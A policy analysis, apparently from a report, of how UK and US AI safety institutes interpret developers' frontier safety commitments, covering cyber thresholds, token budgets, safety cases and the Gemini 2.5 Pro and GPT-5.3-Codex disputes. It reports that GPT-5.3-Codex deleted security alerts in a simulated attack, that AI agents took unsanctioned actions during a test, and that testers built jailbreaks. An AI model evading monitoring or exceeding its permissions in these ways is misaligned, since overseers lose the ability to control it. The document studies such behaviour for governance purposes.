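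OpenAI, not AISI, decided that GPT-5.5 fell below the Critical threshold, and it based that decision on two readings of its own text. In a search for new flaws that lasted several days, GPT-5.5 found what looked like real weaknesses in hardened programs and in some cases gained partial control over how a program behaved, but it never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI treated this as strong evidence for its lower "High" threshold, under which it had already placed GPT-5.5 and two predecessors, and as evidence against Critical. On OpenAI's reading, then, a "functional" exploit has to work from start to finish, and a model that does most of the work but leaves the rest to a human expert stays below Critical. The words "without human intervention" support that reading.

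The other reading is more open to question. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of OpenAI's 15 simulated attacks, including one that required getting past a network's detection tools, which two earlier models had failed. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that the model could not carry out "novel strategies" against hardened targets, because it had done poorly at finding and exploiting new flaws in other tests. But "novel" in the threshold describes the strategy, and an attacker could combine familiar weaknesses in a way no defender had seen. OpenAI may still be right that GPT-5.5 couldn't do this against a hardened target, since one simulation with detection tools is weak evidence that it could. But OpenAI's stated reason depends on a narrower meaning of "novel", which requires finding and exploiting new flaws, and none of AISI's published results on the model test for that.

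AISI's tests of Mythos Preview produced the most striking cyber result in its history, but AISI had hardly any cyber commitment from the developer to interpret. Anthropic's main safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), had four thresholds in the version in force that April, covering known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. None covered cyberattacks. Anthropic decided to give the model only to selected partners for defensive work, and stated outright that this decision did not stem from the policy's requirements. A separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published to comply with a transparency law, does cover cyber offence and sorts models into tiers.

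OpenAI and Anthropic treated broadly similar abilities very differently. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and noted sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, although no threshold required it to. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.5 was below its threshold and released it with extra safeguards. AISI's measurements made this comparison possible, but they could not settle which company had drawn the right conclusion, because AISI had not said what level of ability calls for what response.

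Both system cards use outside findings, mostly as supporting evidence. Anthropic described tests by unnamed partners. AISI was very probably one of them, because the simulated company network, industrial range and caveats closely match AISI's. Anthropic then argued that the model's failure on the industrial range limited how large the improvement could be. The newer version of the model completed a range of that kind within weeks.

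OpenAI was more specific about its safeguards. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a technique that got the model to answer every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check whether the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI's internal safety group found that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company reported that they blocked every serious jailbreak verified in its other outside tests. AISI reported its result without judging whether six hours was long enough. OpenAI released the model without AISI's confirmation of the fix, so it evidently does not think safeguards need that confirmation to be sufficient.

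Outside testers often have little time. SecureBio, a non-profit, tested GPT-5.5's biological abilities in about a week, on versions that differed slightly from the released one. Anthropic described an outside assessment of Mythos Preview's ability to do AI research as "severely time constrained", so the score was a minimum estimate of that ability. When testers run out of time, a low score can mean either that the model lacks an ability or that the testers didn't have time to find it. Developers who treat such a score as showing that a model is under a threshold are choosing the explanation that suits them better.

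Anthropic has been unusually open about how it interprets its own wording. A model meets its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes. Anthropic conceded that on "a very literal reading" Mythos Preview and many other models already did this, simply by making such teams more productive. It rejected that reading and asked instead whether the model gave the kind of boost a team would get from continuous access to a world-leading expert. It found that the model did not, and said it would probably rewrite the threshold to match this interpretation.

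Anthropic (2026) revised the wording on 26 May. It had already clarified its threshold for automated research in April, after readers noticed that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean either faster progress in AI abilities overall or more productive researchers. Mythos 5 came two weeks after the May revision, and Anthropic again placed it below the novel-weapons threshold. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment" than before and added that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

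Anthropic has a good argument for rejecting the literal reading. If any gain in productivity counted, every capable model would cross the threshold, and it would not distinguish between them. But the company chose between the readings after seeing its test results, and it had an interest in the answer. If an institute had published a reading of "significantly help" a year earlier, Anthropic could still have disagreed, but it would have had to explain why.

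### CAISI's comparisons between models

CAISI also tested GPT-5.5 before release. OpenAI reported CAISI's findings in a few sentences, without success rates or computing budgets. In cybersecurity, the model did better than earlier GPT models on two sets of tasks, and experts who probed it by hand saw a "marginal increase" over GPT-5.3-Codex. In biology, CAISI worked with other parts of the US government to assess whether the model could help experts in hypothetical situations relevant to national security. It found no broad increase over a version of GPT-5 that didn't refuse requests.

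AISI described what a model could do and, roughly, to what kind of target, while CAISI compared the model with an earlier one. A comparison is useful to a developer that has already classified the earlier model, because a small increase suggests that the new one belongs in the same class. But small increases add up. If ten successive releases each improved by 5%, each comparison with the previous release would show only a marginal gain, yet the tenth model would be about 63% better than the one the series started from. CAISI's biology test guards against this better than its cyber test because it compared the new model with an older predecessor.

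CAISI also considered a different threat. It asked about help to experts, while OpenAI's High threshold for biology, at least in its April 2025 wording, concerned help to novices. A model might greatly help someone with one year of laboratory training even if it does little for a professional virologist. CAISI's reassuring result therefore has little bearing on that threshold, though it is relevant to a more severe threat.

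In July 2026 the two institutes published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. According to AISI's summary, they concluded that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. This is again a ranking, and it doesn't establish whether Kimi K3 is dangerous. The same month, AISI found that recent open models, whose weights anyone can download, matched leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A model that far behind may well have crossed a threshold that the leaders crossed the previous year, and its developer cannot withdraw it once people have copies.

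The lack of published detail limits how much weight CAISI's findings can have. A reader who disagrees with AISI's view of Mythos Preview can point to the missing defenders or the token limit, because AISI described both. CAISI reported a "marginal increase" without figures, so an outsider can only accept the finding or ignore it. CAISI may have sound reasons to keep details of biological and cyber tests confidential, but the number of tokens allowed per attempt would be of little use to an attacker.

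### How the computing budget moves the line

Of all the choices in a test, the number of tokens a model can use may have the most effect on whether it crosses a threshold. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, reports the results of running the same models on the same tasks with different token limits. Researchers measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes 80% of the time. One recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million.

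Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards once its model succeeds four times out of five at cyber tasks that take an expert two hours. With the smaller budget, this model reaches a third of that threshold, so the developer can release it as it is. With the larger budget, and the same tasks and experts, it reaches double the threshold and the developer has to add the safeguards. If the promise doesn't specify a budget, whoever runs the test decides whether the safeguards are required by choosing one.

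The effect grows as models improve. For the most advanced models, AISI estimated that the same change in budget raises the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. It reasons that longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the tasks that matter most for a threshold about serious attacks. No model completed the 32-step range with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 25 million could have truthfully reported that every model failed.

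AISI itself drew the connection to thresholds in an earlier study with Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models. The study, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The example is hypothetical, but AISI did find that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If the model followed that pattern, it would gain a little over five points per doubling and pass a 20% threshold at around 14 million tokens. A developer that tested it with 10 million would not see it pass the threshold.

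AISI keeps the low 2.5 million limit when it tracks trends so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, the newest models also succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI states that figures produced under the limit understate what models can do. A developer that cited those figures to show that its model was under a threshold would be using them for a purpose AISI had warned against.

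If a threshold concerns real attackers, the test should use a token budget that real attackers could afford. In the March study, an attempt with 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Almost any criminal could pay that, so it is hard to justify a lower limit as realistic. The right upper limit is less clear, because AISI's range scores were still rising at 100 million tokens, and AISI cites work by Epoch AI in which a model made progress on rebuilding software with up to a billion tokens.

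Irregular's proposed measure, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, could help. Suppose each attempt costs $10 and one in twenty succeeds, so a success costs $200. If an expert would need 20 hours at $100 an hour for the same task, the model is ten times cheaper even though it fails 95% of the time. An institute could propose that testers keep raising the budget until a success costs as much as hiring the expert, and count any ability they find below that point. This would settle both how to score the attempts and how large the budget should be. The measure would work less well against a defended network, where nineteen failed attempts might alert the defenders before the twentieth.

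AISI is working on something simpler, which it calls "minimum informative budgets". It raises the budget until a model stops solving harder tasks, and treats any lower budget as too small to show what the model can do. A published minimum would apply to every developer, and AISI could set it without naming any developer's threshold or calling any model safe. It would still rule out some interpretations of the thresholds, because a developer that had tested below the minimum could no longer cite a low score as evidence that its model lacked the ability.

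## Guidance documents that define terms in the commitments

AISI's minimum budgets would be guidance, meaning advice that names no model and applies to every developer. Because guidance is published in advance, an institute that uses it to interpret a term does so before anyone knows which company will benefit. British and American officials have published a good deal of guidance since 2023, much of it about terms in developers' commitments. They have been much more willing to explain how a developer should set a threshold or check a safeguard than to say how high the threshold should be or how well the safeguard must work.

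### The British paper of 2023

The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit. It lists nine kinds of practice that a developer's safety policy might contain, and it defines "risk threshold" in more detail than any other term. To set one, a developer starts with an outcome it wants to avoid, such as releasing a model that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud, and works out which dangerous capabilities could lead to it. The developer then turns the threshold into specific, testable observations, so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met it. The government also recommended buffers, lower thresholds that trigger action early and make the main threshold harder to overshoot.

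Some thresholds that developers used in 2026 fail this test. A reader with all of OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5 could still disagree with the company about whether the model was capable of "novel strategies". Anthropic found two readings of "significantly help" that gave opposite answers for Mythos Preview.

The government added, however, that the science of evaluation was too young for any set of tests to detect every risk reliably, so developers might also consider expert forecasts and unexpected findings. This brings back some of the disagreement that the testable observations were supposed to remove, because two observers can weigh the same forecast differently and reach different answers.

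The paper is also relevant to the promise to test before "deployment". The government recommended assessing risks before development as well as before release, because a dangerous model could leak, be stolen or cause harm "during internal deployment". It therefore used "deployment" in the wider sense that includes use by a company's own staff.

Officials wrote the paper with help from companies, research institutes and civil society so that outsiders could "understand, interpret and compare" developers' safety policies. But they wrote that the government was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies" and that companies would be best placed to decide which practices applied to them. A critic could therefore use the paper to question a vague threshold, and the developer could reply that the government had left the matter to developers' judgement.

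### AISI's guidance since the Seoul summit

After the Seoul summit, where companies promised to publish safety frameworks, AISI began working on what a framework should contain. In September 2024 it published the call for submissions to an invite-only conference on safety frameworks for AI companies and researchers. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) then summarised current thinking from companies, governments and researchers. The paper is AISI's most direct comment on the Seoul text. It divides a safety framework into three core areas: identifying and assessing risks, reducing them, and governance, which includes who makes the decisions. By this division, a company that published only a list of tests and safeguards would have left out governance, a core part of what it promised.

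The paper appeared on 5 February 2025, less than a week before the Paris summit at which the Seoul signatories' frameworks were due. Unless companies had seen the ideas at the conference, it came too late to shape their first frameworks. Buhl and her co-authors offered it as an overview and a starting point for discussion. Because the paper uses the phrase "emerging practices", a reluctant developer can also easily reply that a particular practice hasn't emerged yet.

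AISI published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse in the same week. They describe five steps, in which the developer states what its safeguards have to achieve, describes the safeguards, collects evidence on how well they work, plans how to reassess them after release, and justifies its conclusion that all this is sufficient. The order is important because a developer that sets the requirement after seeing the test results can choose one that its safeguards already meet. The principles thus partly define "sufficient" as meeting a requirement that the developer wrote down first, but they let the developer decide what that requirement is.

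A few days later AISI published papers on safety cases, which it had been working on since the previous summer. In a safety case, a developer argues step by step, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear power and aviation already use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how safety cases might work for AI. Buhl and colleagues wrote it for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and its lead author also led AISI's paper on safety frameworks.

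In their account, a safety case specifies its safety objectives and the setting in which it holds, then gives arguments and evidence that the system meets those objectives. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe unless the arguments convince them otherwise. A developer must show that its model stayed below the threshold in its own framework and also explain why a model just below that threshold would be safe enough. This requirement amounts to a position on the Seoul promise about "intolerable" risk, because a developer that has to justify its threshold to somebody else cannot settle what is tolerable just by publishing one.

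In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if a system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. If a model without safeguards carried a yearly risk of one in ten thousand, the developer's safeguards would have to remove more than 99.9% of it. Removing 99% would leave a risk of one in a million, ten times the threshold. The threshold is only an illustration, and nobody can observe a probability that small directly, so any estimate would depend on a long chain of assumptions. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that some critics think safety cases create a false sense of assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

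AISI published a more practical example in May 2025. In it, an imaginary developer has experts attack its safeguards and records how much effort they need to get past them. The developer then uses a quantitative model to estimate how many would-be attackers that effort would deter and how much misuse would remain. It repeats the estimate after release as new attacks appear. AISI presents the example as one way of making the argument and does not suggest that developers have to follow it.

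The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) covers the period before a model's release. AISI published this statement on 12 October, three weeks after the Prime Minister had promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely. AISI believes that rapid progress has outpaced several existing practices for managing risk, especially since risks now emerge while a company is still developing a model. The statement therefore sets out the new practices and controls AISI considers most urgent. AISI had recently encountered the problem itself, when AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests.

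AISI stated that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wanted to work with industry and others to help establish best practice, which "could later inform formal technical standards". On the same day, the AI minister told developers to control risks "adequately" or hold a system back. He phrased this as a requirement, which AISI avoided doing, although it could have helped to define "adequately".

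The AI Security Institute's later *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) defines a system's "monitorability" as how far people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Like the other definitions, this one helps developers and critics discuss the same thing, but it does not specify how much monitorability is enough.

### The American drafts and the international network

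NIST's closest equivalent is a draft called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). "Dual-use" refers to models that could do serious harm as well as good. The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, and invited public comments on both. Under the voluntary guidelines, developers would anticipate how people might misuse a model, measure that risk, and put proportionate safeguards in place. The second draft put more emphasis on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. This helps testers choose a baseline for judging whether a model gives "meaningful help", though they still have to decide which date and tools the baseline should use.

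Within days of the second draft, President Trump revoked the executive order under which NIST had started the work. The document was still a draft in June 2025, when the word "safety" was removed from the institute's name. A developer could cite it as a sign of what NIST's specialists thought, but a draft from a previous administration carries little weight with a company that prefers another reading.

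NIST's later draft, AI 800-2, dates from early 2026 and covers how to choose and run automated benchmark tests of language models and report the results. This focus on measurement fits CAISI's present instructions better than advice on when to release a model would.

The international network of institutes built on that draft for its first best-practice document, completed in July 2026. The network's members come from nine countries and the European Union, and include AISI and CAISI. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network wrote the document for third-party evaluators. It covers how to define the purpose of a test, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full ability, and keep proper records. For comparability, it recommends that evaluators pay attention to both the settings under which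 a model produces its answers and the criteria for scoring them. Choices about settings and scoring accounted for many of the possible disagreements about GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview.

Some members published their own articles alongside it. The Canadian institute argued that evaluators should state their purpose and methods clearly but withhold sensitive details, such as biological and cyber datasets. By that standard, CAISI could have published more about its tests of GPT-5.5 than the few sentences that OpenAI reported. The French institute advised evaluators with limited resources to work out first which decision a test will inform and which results would change the next step. An institute that followed this advice when testing a model against a developer's threshold would have to decide beforehand which results would count as crossing it. That decision would be an interpretation of the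 commitment, and the institute could publish it.

### When a safeguard is sufficient

Four of these texts bear on the same question, which is when safeguards are good enough for a developer to release a dangerous model.

| Source | Safeguards are good enough when | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on GPT-5.5 | they "sufficiently minimize" the risk | How much risk may remain |
| UK government, 2023 | the remaining risk meets set criteria, for example "as low as reasonably practicable" | Which criteria to use, and what is practicable |
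| AISI, 2025 principles | evidence shows that they meet requirements stated beforehand | How demanding the requirements should be |
| NIST, AI 800-1 draft | they are proportionate to the risk of misuse | How strong a safeguard each level of risk calls for |

GPT-5.5, whose safeguards AISI's experts defeated in six hours and whose final safeguards AISI could not check, shows how much depends on the choice.

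OpenAI's wording contains no quantity, so it is consistent with either six hours or sixty. Under NIST's wording, whether six hours is enough would depend on the harm. Six hours of expert work might be a proportionate obstacle if the model only helped people deface websites, but a poor one if it helped them shut down a hospital's computers. A developer that used the same safeguards for both would need to explain why, but NIST's draft doesn't provide a way to measure how much stronger the safeguards should be in the second case.

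In British safety law, "as low as reasonably practicable" roughly means that whoever creates a risk must take a further precaution unless the burden would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. On that reading, the important fact about GPT-5.5 is that AISI did not check a working version. If OpenAI could have sent AISI one and waited a few days for the result, it would have needed a good reason not to. This is probably the most demanding of the four readings in this case, although the government mentioned the phrase only as one example of a criterion that developers might use.

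Under AISI's principles, whether OpenAI's safeguards passed depends on what OpenAI had required of them before the test. If it had required them to withstand ten hours of expert attack, the first version failed, and evidence about the final version would have to come from a source other than AISI. If it had required only two hours, even the first version passed.

AISI's example from May 2025 goes further because it connects the hours needed to overcome an obstacle to the harm that could follow. In it, 200 people a year would like to use the model for a serious attack, and a six-hour obstacle deters 90% of them. If the model enables one in ten of the remaining 20 to succeed, the result is two serious attacks a year. Both the number of attackers and the share who give up are hard to estimate. AISI's testers are also unusually skilled, so a typical criminal might need weeks to find the same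 technique, though only minutes if somebody had posted it online. But because the example states its numbers, people who disagree can identify which one they dispute.

Even perfect estimates would not settle whether two attacks a year is too many, and none of the four texts does either. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds" first on its list of gaps in British policy. It concluded that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. If ministers set a limit, AISI's method could turn it into a requirement for safeguards. With a limit of one serious attack a year, the safeguards in this example would have to deter 95% of attackers instead of 90%.

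### Evidence of uptake

The oldest document, which the British government published in October 2023, shows the clearest sign of influence. It recommended that developers set thresholds in advance, attach specific safeguards to each, prepare to pause if the safeguards weren't ready, and consult governments about the thresholds. Seven months later, sixteen companies promised versions of all four at Seoul. Their commitments also kept a weaker form of the agreement test, in a note that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached.

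This doesn't show that developers deferred to guidance, though. The British government helped bring about the Seoul commitments, so it could carry its own ideas from one text to the other. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that companies began publishing policies of this kind in September 2023. That was a month before the British paper, so some of the paper's ideas probably came from developers.

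More recently, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, stated that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run" (reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward). Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. AISI had promoted safety cases for two years by then, and some of that work had probably reached OpenAI. But OpenAI presented them as already used in other safety-critical industries, and Buhl, Sett and colleagues had noted interest from Anthropic and Google DeepMind as early as October 2024. OpenAI also called safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it accepted the general idea without committing to a particular standard of proof.

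Use of AISI's software is much easier to establish. AISI made Inspect, its toolkit for building and running tests, freely available in 2024. The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research dropped its own system after a three-month trial and now builds all its new tests on Inspect. METR has also built its testing platform on Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several other national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, and they think it could become the industry's standard tool.

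Since Apollo tests models for OpenAI, some of the results in system cards were probably produced with Inspect, AISI's software. That gives AISI influence over how people test, and shared software makes results easier to reproduce. But the software has little effect on what a threshold means, because a tester can set a budget of 2 million tokens or 100 million, and can count a task as passed after one success in sixteen attempts or only after thirteen.

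Anthropic did not refer to guidance from an institute when it explained why it reworded its thresholds on automated research and novel weapons. The outside guidance that METR added to its comparison of safety frameworks in December 2025 came from texts linked to the European Union's AI Act and a Californian law. METR may simply have thought its readers needed to know about new legal duties, but developers would also pay attention to those duties first.

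On the four-step scale of weight, AISI's general ideas have reached the second step, where people use them when they are helpful. Its specific readings may not have reached even that step. A developer that treated AISI's principles as needing a reasoned answer would have stated its safeguard requirement before testing, or publicly explained why it hadn't. OpenAI reported the six-hour result and its own conclusion. Under the principles, it would also have stated the requirement that connected them.

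### Whether guidance only records what companies do

The most serious criticism of this guidance is that industry largely supplies its content. Six of the nine processes in the 2023 British paper matched promises that leading companies had already made that July. AISI's 2025 paper summarises the current thinking of companies and others, and companies attended the conference that preceded it. The October 2026 statement came two weeks after OpenAI published its own guidelines for safer training. If an institute presents what developers tell it they already do as best practice, they will comply easily without making anyone safer.

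Such guidance could make matters worse. Suppose five of six leading developers test their safeguards for 100 hours before release, and competition then leads four of them to cut this to 20. An institute that revises its guidance to match common practice will lower the standard to 20 hours. The developer that kept to 100 will look overcautious, and the four that cut their testing can cite a government institute in their defence.

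Industry can also describe its own practice without a government's help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* covers how developers test for dangerous abilities. The Forum, which leading developers founded, presents it as "a snapshot of current practices". This is useful, but a public institute needs to add to it.

Institutes' guidance can do more than record developers' practice, because it has included ideas from outside the industry. The British government suggested monitoring misuse and controlling training data, two processes that went beyond the existing promises and the new scaling policies. It took the phrase "as low as reasonably practicable" from older fields of safety, and safety cases came from industries such as nuclear power. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared developers' frameworks with international risk management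 standards to see where they agreed and what each could learn from the other. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises the Oxford research as finding that the frameworks increasingly share a structure but differ in terminology and detail, and generally don't refer to the wider literature on risk management, which an institute could bring into its guidance.

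Even guidance that only records common practice can make developers' promises comparable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers' frameworks differ in how they define thresholds, how often they require tests, how large a buffer they leave and how much they promise to do. These differences can matter more than the threshold itself. Suppose two developers set a threshold of 50% on the same test, and both their models start at 35% and improve by five percentage points a month. The first developer tests monthly and acts at 40%, so it acts after one month, two months before its model reaches the threshold. The second tests every six months and acts at 50%, so it first notices the problem when its model has reached 65%, three months after it crossed the threshold.

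If guidance required both companies to publish their buffers and testing intervals in the same terms, anyone could see the difference, and the institute would not need to decide which buffer was right. Industry also has an interest in such guidance, because a careful developer gains little from its caution if customers and governments can't tell it from a careless one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on safety frameworks found "a clear need" for more research, norms and established guidance.

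This reply works for definitions and reporting methods but not for levels. Developers can agree on what a buffer is and all choose one that is too small, and comparing them would then show only which is least bad. A shared vocabulary can also make a weak framework look stronger than it is. The legal scholar Jonas Schuett has argued that the high cost of pausing development gives companies a strong incentive to comply superficially, and a company can easily adopt the right headings and terms without changing its decisions.

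The way an institute consults affects how far it can go beyond existing practice. NIST let anyone comment on its drafts, so critics of the industry could object publicly before the text was final. AISI's conference on safety frameworks was by invitation only, though it included independent researchers as well as companies. Developers need to take part in either case because they have most of the evidence on what is feasible. An institute could use that evidence without adopting the companies' conclusions if it published the options it considered, developers' objections to the stricter ones, and the reasons for its choice. Readers could then tell, for example, whether it rejected a 100-hour test because it found that 20 hours revealed the same weaknesses, or because four companies said 100 hours was too expensive.

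## Disputed commitments on which the institutes have given no ruling

Critics have accused several developers of breaking their commitments, and the accusations often depend on what a word in the commitment means. Two well-documented disputes concern Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. AISI had access to both models at some stage, and CAISI had access to at least the second. The White House Accord of September 2026 is too new to have produced such a dispute, but developers already have to act on its wording. Neither institute appears to have said publicly how it interprets the words at issue in any of the three cases.

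### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the meaning of "deploying"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 with the label "experimental" and no safety report. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that Google claimed to have tested the model internally before release and promised a report later. Google did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American institute had tested it, although AISI had received earlier Gemini models.

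According to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, explained the missing safety report on 3 April by saying that an experimental release let Google try out a model in a limited way and improve it, and that the report would come with the full launch. Days earlier, Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

Google then disclosed its outside testing in stages. Most of the dates below come from *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper by the activist group PauseAI.

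| Date in 2025 | What Google released | What it disclosed about outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | The "experimental" model | Nothing |
| 16 April | A "preview" version, with a short safety report | Nothing |
| 28 April | A 17-page update to the report | That it had used some, without naming them |
| By the end of June | Further technical reports | No names, and nothing on governments |
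| 29 August | A statement to the press | AISI and several private groups, with AISI receiving the model only after 25 March |

Google's August statement was a reply to *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (PauseAI UK, 2025), an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. They argued that a model has been "deployed in every meaningful sense" once anyone on the internet can use it, whatever it is labelled. They asked Google to adopt that definition, set a timetable for safety reports, and name each model's outside testers and the dates of their tests. Google answered that it was fulfilling its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*), but it offered no definition of its own.

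The parliamentarians were probably right about the meaning of "deployment". In its 2023 paper, the British government had used the word broadly enough to cover use by a company's own staff, and it would be odd if it did not also cover a release to hundreds of millions of people outside the company.

However, winning that argument would not have proved that Google broke clause I. The clause requires a company to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and Google said it had done so. Companies should also consider outside evaluations, but only "as appropriate". Clause VII, on transparency, has no deadline in AGORA's copy of the text, so a report published three weeks after a release is not clearly late. The 2023 White House commitments, which Google had also signed, tie reports more closely to releases. An "experimental" label might matter more under those commitments, because a company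 could argue that such a release isn't a major one.

Critics had a better case under clause VIII, which requires companies to explain "how, if at all" governments and others take part in assessing their models. PauseAI accused Google of explicitly violating this clause, but of violating only the spirit of clause I. Clause VIII refers to a company's "models and systems" in general, so its wording allows two readings. Google could argue that one description of its usual practice is enough, while the parliamentarians wanted an answer for every release. The parliamentarians' reading fits the clause's purpose better, since someone deciding whether to trust a new model learns little from a description of the company's usual practice.

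AISI could have settled part of this dispute without interpreting any commitment, because it knew whether it had received the model before the release. The journalists were asking about this in April, but the public did not learn the answer until August, when Google gave it.

Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a member of Parliament asked what assessment the Secretary of State had made of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The minister Feryal Clark replied on 7 July that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that AISI had "ongoing discussions" with developers about their safety frameworks. She gave no assessment, and welcomed Google's recent framework and its plans to publish safety cases. When asked the same day how the government would get all the signatories to honour their promises, she began her answer with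 the same words, according to Parallel Parliament.

By the following January, when a member asked a further question, it was known that Google had given AISI early access to its next major model, Gemini 3. The criticism may have encouraged Google to do this. The member asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan, the AI minister, answered that the government "does not give a running commentary" on tests or access because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that AISI aims to publish results where it can.

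### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing condition

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" for cyber ability. OpenAI had no definite proof that the model had reached that threshold but could not rule it out.

The dispute concerns the row on High cyber ability in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). One column describes the risks of that ability, including the risk that a model could bypass the sandboxes and monitoring OpenAI uses to constrain its models. According to the table, this risk arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. The next column lists the safeguards OpenAI requires. One entry calls for safeguards against misalignment (a model working against what its developers intended) "for large-scale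 internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that GPT-5.3-Codex's High cyber ability was enough to require safeguards that OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI said that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported both positions. OpenAI had already given its reading in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), where it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the commitment's wording was ambiguous and would clarify its "intended meaning" in future versions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

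OpenAI's reading fits the table as a whole. The safeguards are presumably meant to address the risks listed beside them, and the only listed risk that clearly calls for misalignment safeguards is the one involving autonomy. A second table also requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has both long-range autonomy and High ability in any category. That rule would add little for cyber if High cyber ability were enough by itself to require misalignment safeguards.

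The critics' reading fits the disputed entry better. OpenAI's drafters included one condition, large-scale internal deployment, and could easily have added another. At least one outsider read the framework this way long before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, described cyber as the only category that triggers this kind of safeguard. OpenAI may well be telling the truth about what it meant, but people who relied on the published text could not have known its intentions.

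The answer mattered because OpenAI conceded that its monitoring of models inside the company worked only after the fact, and so could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy the safeguards report that internal deployment risks would require. OpenAI therefore probably broke the commitment as its critics read it, but kept it under its own reading if the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had to rely on proxies, such as the public benchmark TerminalBench.

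CAISI had more direct evidence on this point from testing the model before release. OpenAI reported that CAISI saw the model make "meaningful progress" on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. The model was still finding new results after 50 million tokens or more. This is not proof, because CAISI's experts may have guided the model, and analysing software for a long time is different from carrying out an attack. The model also solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that Irregular, a testing company, gave it.

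In one of OpenAI's own simulated attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alarms, then found a key in a log file, got into the system that collected the alerts, and deleted them. OpenAI had exposed the key by mistake, and the model failed the exercise once OpenAI fixed the problem. Still, the model's actions resemble the bypassing of monitoring that the framework warns about.

CAISI could have told the public whether tens of hours of progress counted as evidence of long-range autonomy under the framework. OpenAI described CAISI's finding in a section on safeguards against misuse, not in the passage on autonomy. AISI's published contribution also concerned misuse. In about ten hours, its testers found a jailbreak that, with many retries, worked on most of OpenAI's test requests. That finding was useful to OpenAI but has no bearing on which reading of the framework was right.

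By then the dispute also raised a legal question, because California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

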